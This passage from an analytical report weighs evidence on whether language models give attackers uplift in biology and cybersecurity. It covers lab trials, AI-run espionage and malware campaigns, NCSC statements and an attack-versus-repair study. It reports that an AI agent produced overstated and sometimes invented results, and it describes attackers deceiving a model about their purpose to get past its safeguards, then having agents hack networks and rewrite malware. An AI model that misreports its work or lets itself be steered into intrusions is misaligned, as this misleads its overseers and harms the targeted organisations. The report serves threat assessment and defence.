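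METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a commentary by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. Righetti writes that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Lowering them seems justified for the models of mid-2025. Given the trial's result, those models probably don't give novices a very large benefit, but they may give a modest one.

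### Why written tests show larger gains

In February 2026, the same month as the Active Site paper, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

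The most obvious explanation is that a model can answer a written question by itself, so a novice can copy the answer and get the model's score without learning anything. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse. A laboratory participant can't copy a result, and one mistake can ruin several days of work, whereas a wrong answer on a test usually affects only that question.

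The two ratios also can't be compared directly, because Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is based on correct answers and Hong and colleagues' 1.42 on completed procedures. Only ten people did Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice and short written tasks, alternating between working with and without models. A few participants found some of the test questions online. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models.

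Amazon's study makes it harder to attribute all of the disagreement to the difference between written and laboratory work, because its participants also worked at computers and Gupta and colleagues still found no material uplift in biology. A novice writing a plan has to notice what is missing, which is difficult without knowing the field, whereas a novice answering test questions can see from them what to ask. Some of the disagreement may also come from the studies' use of different models and from Amazon's strict rule for counting a gain.

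A reanalysis of the Active Site trial suggests that wrong choices, rather than poor hands-on skill, explain some of the failures in the DNA assembly task. The task begins with choices that a person can make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the others seemed to lack hands-on skill. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They found that many of the 56 had requested several options, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% rather than 21%.

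Models often gave wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also handle badly written questions better. The 41% could still be too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, and nobody knows how the others would have done with the right choices. But the finding weakens the view that manual skill explains the whole result, because some of the failure came from the kind of problem that models have since become better at solving.

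### Is hands-on skill still a barrier?

Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people use the term "tacit knowledge" too broadly. They distinguish basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which can take years to develop. They point out that thousands of secondary-school and university students learn the basics, and they think the simplest forms of misuse would need little more.

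The Active Site trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But more than 90% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even in an equipped and supplied laboratory. Students also have teachers, so their success doesn't show how well someone would do alone. The need for basic skill is probably a weaker barrier than people who emphasize it suggest, but completing a long procedure requires much more than that.

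Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text describes badly. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model find a fault. More practised users might have benefited more, but heavier users in the trial did not do significantly better at growing cells.

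*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) makes the stronger claim that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. It supports this with examples of what models can explain. Accurate guidance is a reason for concern, but the examples do not show that a novice could follow it or could not have found it elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis. It also points out that experts in neighbouring fields may use models to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trial of novices cannot measure that, and Righetti expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run.

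Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The work suggests that machines may come to supply the hands-on skill for at least some experiments, though Turner notes that it does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with the laboratory.

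No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as something for the future. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes running new trials about every six months and preparing safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a repeat of Active Site's trial that instead found a fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

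## What have real attackers done with language models, and who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Real attackers don't take part in trials, so outsiders learn about them mainly from AI companies that catch customers misusing their models and from government agencies that help victims. Neither source has a comparison group, so this evidence can show that attackers use models, and sometimes how, but gives only a rough idea of what the same people would have managed without them.

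### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent to break into organisations and copy their data. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

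The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, from mapping networks to sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and built the software that directed the agents. They also decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen logins and which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

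The 80 to 90% figure measures the amount of work, not its importance, since ten minutes choosing a victim can matter more than four hours of scanning. The group also had to misrepresent the work to the model and then check its results, which were often overstated and sometimes invented. They included logins that did not work and public information presented as a discovery. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the case is weak evidence about what a novice could do.

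Several security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's announcement. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt, and that Kevin Beaumont objected that it lacked indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders look for the same intruders. According to the news site CyberScoop, Beaumont also complained that people could already do what Anthropic described with existing tools. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers had got models to do anything nobody else could.

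Beaumont's first objection was fair. Without those traces, outsiders had to take Anthropic's account largely on trust, and the company had a commercial interest in it, since it argued in the same report that defenders need models with these abilities. The objection that nothing was new is weaker. Anthropic itself wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available software, but the model may still have added a great deal if it let a small staff use that software against 30 organisations at once.

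### Malware that a model rewrites

The Codex paper suggested in 2021 that a more capable model might help people make polymorphic malware. In November 2025, Google's threat-intelligence group described an experimental program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google considered the program unfinished and had seen no sign that it could compromise a victim's device.

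Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more serious case. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage had agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it, and the group then prepared the new version for live operations. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

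Attackers have used the 2021 idea, but it is unclear how much it helped them. Anthropic writes that capable attackers can now evade detections faster than defenders produce them, "at least in theory". Much of the stolen email came from compromised online accounts, which an intruder can read without any malware on the victim's computer.

The Russian group's method was probably also more practical than the one Google found. A program that queries a model from an infected machine needs a connection that defenders can notice and the model's owner can cut off. The Russian group rewrote its code beforehand, so the finished malware did not need to query a model to change its code.

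### Smaller groups, larger campaigns

Anthropic found that criminals and individuals had since adopted the way of working it described in November 2025. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of the work. In another break-in, attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

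CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlights two more cases. A lone activist used stolen access to AI models in a campaign against European political parties. Two Chinese undergraduates ran an automated search for software flaws that found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month, though flaws that a model reports may turn out to be harmless or imaginary.

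Anthropic concludes from cases like these that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, though it warns that it selected its most notable cases, not typical ones. In a broader study, Anthropic looked at 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk users were now distinguished from low-risk ones by their ability to organise agents into an operation, rather than by technical skill. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, so it presumably under-represents the most careful attackers.

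The 2026 report partly addresses Beaumont's complaint. Anthropic included indicators of compromise for the Russian campaign, and Microsoft had already published its own account of part of the campaign in July. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the attacks happened, but not Anthropic's description of how much of the work the model did.

Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, gives a quite different account in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026). She says that attackers who rely on AI make many mistakes and that there is little evidence of greater sophistication. Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic can read what its customers asked the model to do, and it published the most striking examples. A researcher who sees only the finished attack may recognise AI use partly by its mistakes, and so miss competent uses.

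### The British agency's two statements

Britain's NCSC does not sell a model, and it hears from victims regardless of which model the attacker used. In September 2026 its evidence still pointed to a future problem. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found.

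Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a post on attacks that use agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes it at length. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. Attackers were combining software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and easier to run in large numbers.

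The agency added that none of the weaknesses attacked were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing that was not already available. It still described the result as "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if agents save attackers labour without giving them new methods, since an agent can keep testing for weaknesses without a person doing the work. The attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC cautioned that future software might be stealthier.

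AI-assisted attacks can rise without a rise in attacks overall. Suppose criminals carried out 1,000 attacks in one month, 50 of them with AI, and 1,000 the next month, 200 of them with AI. AI-assisted attacks would have quadrupled while the total stayed the same. To know how much extra harm models caused, we would also need the total number of attacks.

Deciding which attacks to count as AI-assisted is also hard. Suppose thieves spend months deceiving a company's staff and then hijack an AI tool the company had installed. A headline might call this an AI attack. The case would be good evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they install AI tools, but poor evidence that a model made the thieves more capable, because they could have done everything else without one.

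The NCSC's second statement, on 1 December, told organisations to reassess their risk after news that two OpenAI models had taken over the Zero Energy range. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency considered any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. It thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its published security standards. It did not think the test proved that AI could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation. It also expected such attacks to be detectable, although detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

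### Do cheaper attacks count as a serious danger?

Hardly anyone in this dispute now denies that attackers use models. They disagree about how much it matters when the attacks themselves are familiar.

Anthropic argues that models have removed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate states from individuals. McKay (2026), in *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told organisations in August 2026 that they would have to improve their security with "unprecedented speed". Both companies also sell AI for defence. Horne, who does not, similarly argues that attackers can now find and exploit, on a huge scale, flaws that organisations have tolerated for years, although AI has not created new kinds of attack.

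On the other side, Beaumont and Larson see little that is new or sophisticated. The strongest evidence for their view is the NCSC's statement that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed, which gives 20 break-ins. If agents lower the cost of an attempt so much that the number of attempts rises to 10,000, and the success rate stays the same, there will be 200 break-ins. To bring the number back to 20, defenders would have to cut the success rate to 0.2%. Basic defences still decide the outcome in this example, but they have to work ten times as well to keep the damage where it was. So the fact that an attack was preventable doesn't show that the model added little to it.

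Larson's point about mistakes is a better objection, since sloppy attacks should succeed less often. If agents' mistakes cut the success rate in the example from 2% to 0.2%, the extra attempts would achieve nothing. However, agents have improved quickly, as RAND's re-test showed, and attackers can tolerate more failures when each attempt costs little.

"Basic defences" are also less reassuring than they sound, because the standard is rising. In its December statement, the NCSC asked for fixes to internet-facing systems within hours, not days. Organisations have been told to install updates for decades, but many have never done it nearly that fast. On balance, cheaper versions of known attacks do seem to give attackers serious uplift, mostly against organisations that were already behind on security.

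### Can models repair software as well as they attack it?

Defenders can use the same models, so a gain for attackers is not necessarily a net loss for everyone else. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* by giving agents flawed software and asking them either to exploit the flaw or to repair it. A repair had to stop the attack and leave the software working. Programmed tests, rather than another model, graded the results.

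Part of the study used five software environments whose flaws were not public, so that no agent could have read the answer during training. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit. On average across seven combinations of model and supporting software, agents scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments, by 0.17 and 0.06, and higher at attack in the other three, by 0.19, 0.33 and 0.52. In two of those three, the average repair score was zero. Agents also scored higher at repair on two further sets of cryptographic problems.

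Heldt and colleagues also compared three models on 209 flaws that were already public.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 points |

The last difference could be due to chance. The two OpenAI models ran in the same supporting software, and GPT-5.5 managed 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. If that pattern held more widely, better models would favour attackers, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

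Repairs that stopped the original attack did not always stop others. In 524 checks where the original attack no longer worked, a different attack succeeded 92 times, or about 18%. Some of these checks ran while the defending agent was still working, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished repairs. The results still show that stopping one attack is a poor test of whether software is safe.

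The study can't settle who gains more overall. Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well, and the attack and repair tasks have different standards of success, so a score of 0.5 on one is not equivalent to 0.5 on the other. They also measured what agents do alone, not how much agents help people. Most importantly, after a defender writes a repair, somebody still has to install it on every affected machine.

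David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who co-wrote the November post, thinks this favours attackers for now. According to Martin, Chismon argued that an attack either works or doesn't, which gives an agent a clear signal to learn from, while defence often provides no such signal. An attacker also loses little when an attack fails, but a failed defensive action can shut down the systems it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon's argument applies most strongly to companies that run software written by others. A software maker can test a repair on a copy before releasing it, so it can use agents much more freely.

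### Head starts and hurried repairs

AI companies have tried to help defenders by letting them use the most capable models first. Tidy's *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* reports that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that governments, technology companies and banks could secure their systems before a wider release. OpenAI has run a similar programme for approved partners. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, some of them in major operating systems. Defenders gain whenever a software maker fixes one of these flaws before attackers find it.

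The restriction seems to have held, at least for a while. In the cyber operations that Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026, it found no malicious activity on its Mythos or Fable models. The attackers used weaker models that were available to any customer, so holding back the best model did not prevent such attacks.

One company also can't control how long the head start lasts. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, describes Mythos as one example of a class of abilities that will probably spread, and cites rival systems from OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the leaders by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to match the cyber abilities of the newest models during 2027. The gap is already small on some tasks. On the nonpublic flaws, Heldt and colleagues recorded an average attack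 score of 0.52 for the open-weight Kimi K3 and 0.60 for Anthropic's Opus 5.

If open-weight models catch up after five months, an organisation that takes six months to install a fix gets no protection from the head start. Early access therefore helps most where fixes reach users quickly, and the number of fixes is making quick delivery harder. Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".

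Installing updates quickly is also risky, because an update can break the system it was supposed to protect. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. If one urgent update in 200 causes a serious failure, an organisation that installs 100 of them a year has a 39% chance of at least one such failure, and one that installs 300 has a 78% chance. Testing each update first would lower the risk but leave the flaw open for longer. The NCSC's first recommendation to organisations in December was to take systems off the internet wherever they do not need to be there, which partly avoids this dilemma by leaving fewer systems to patch within hours.
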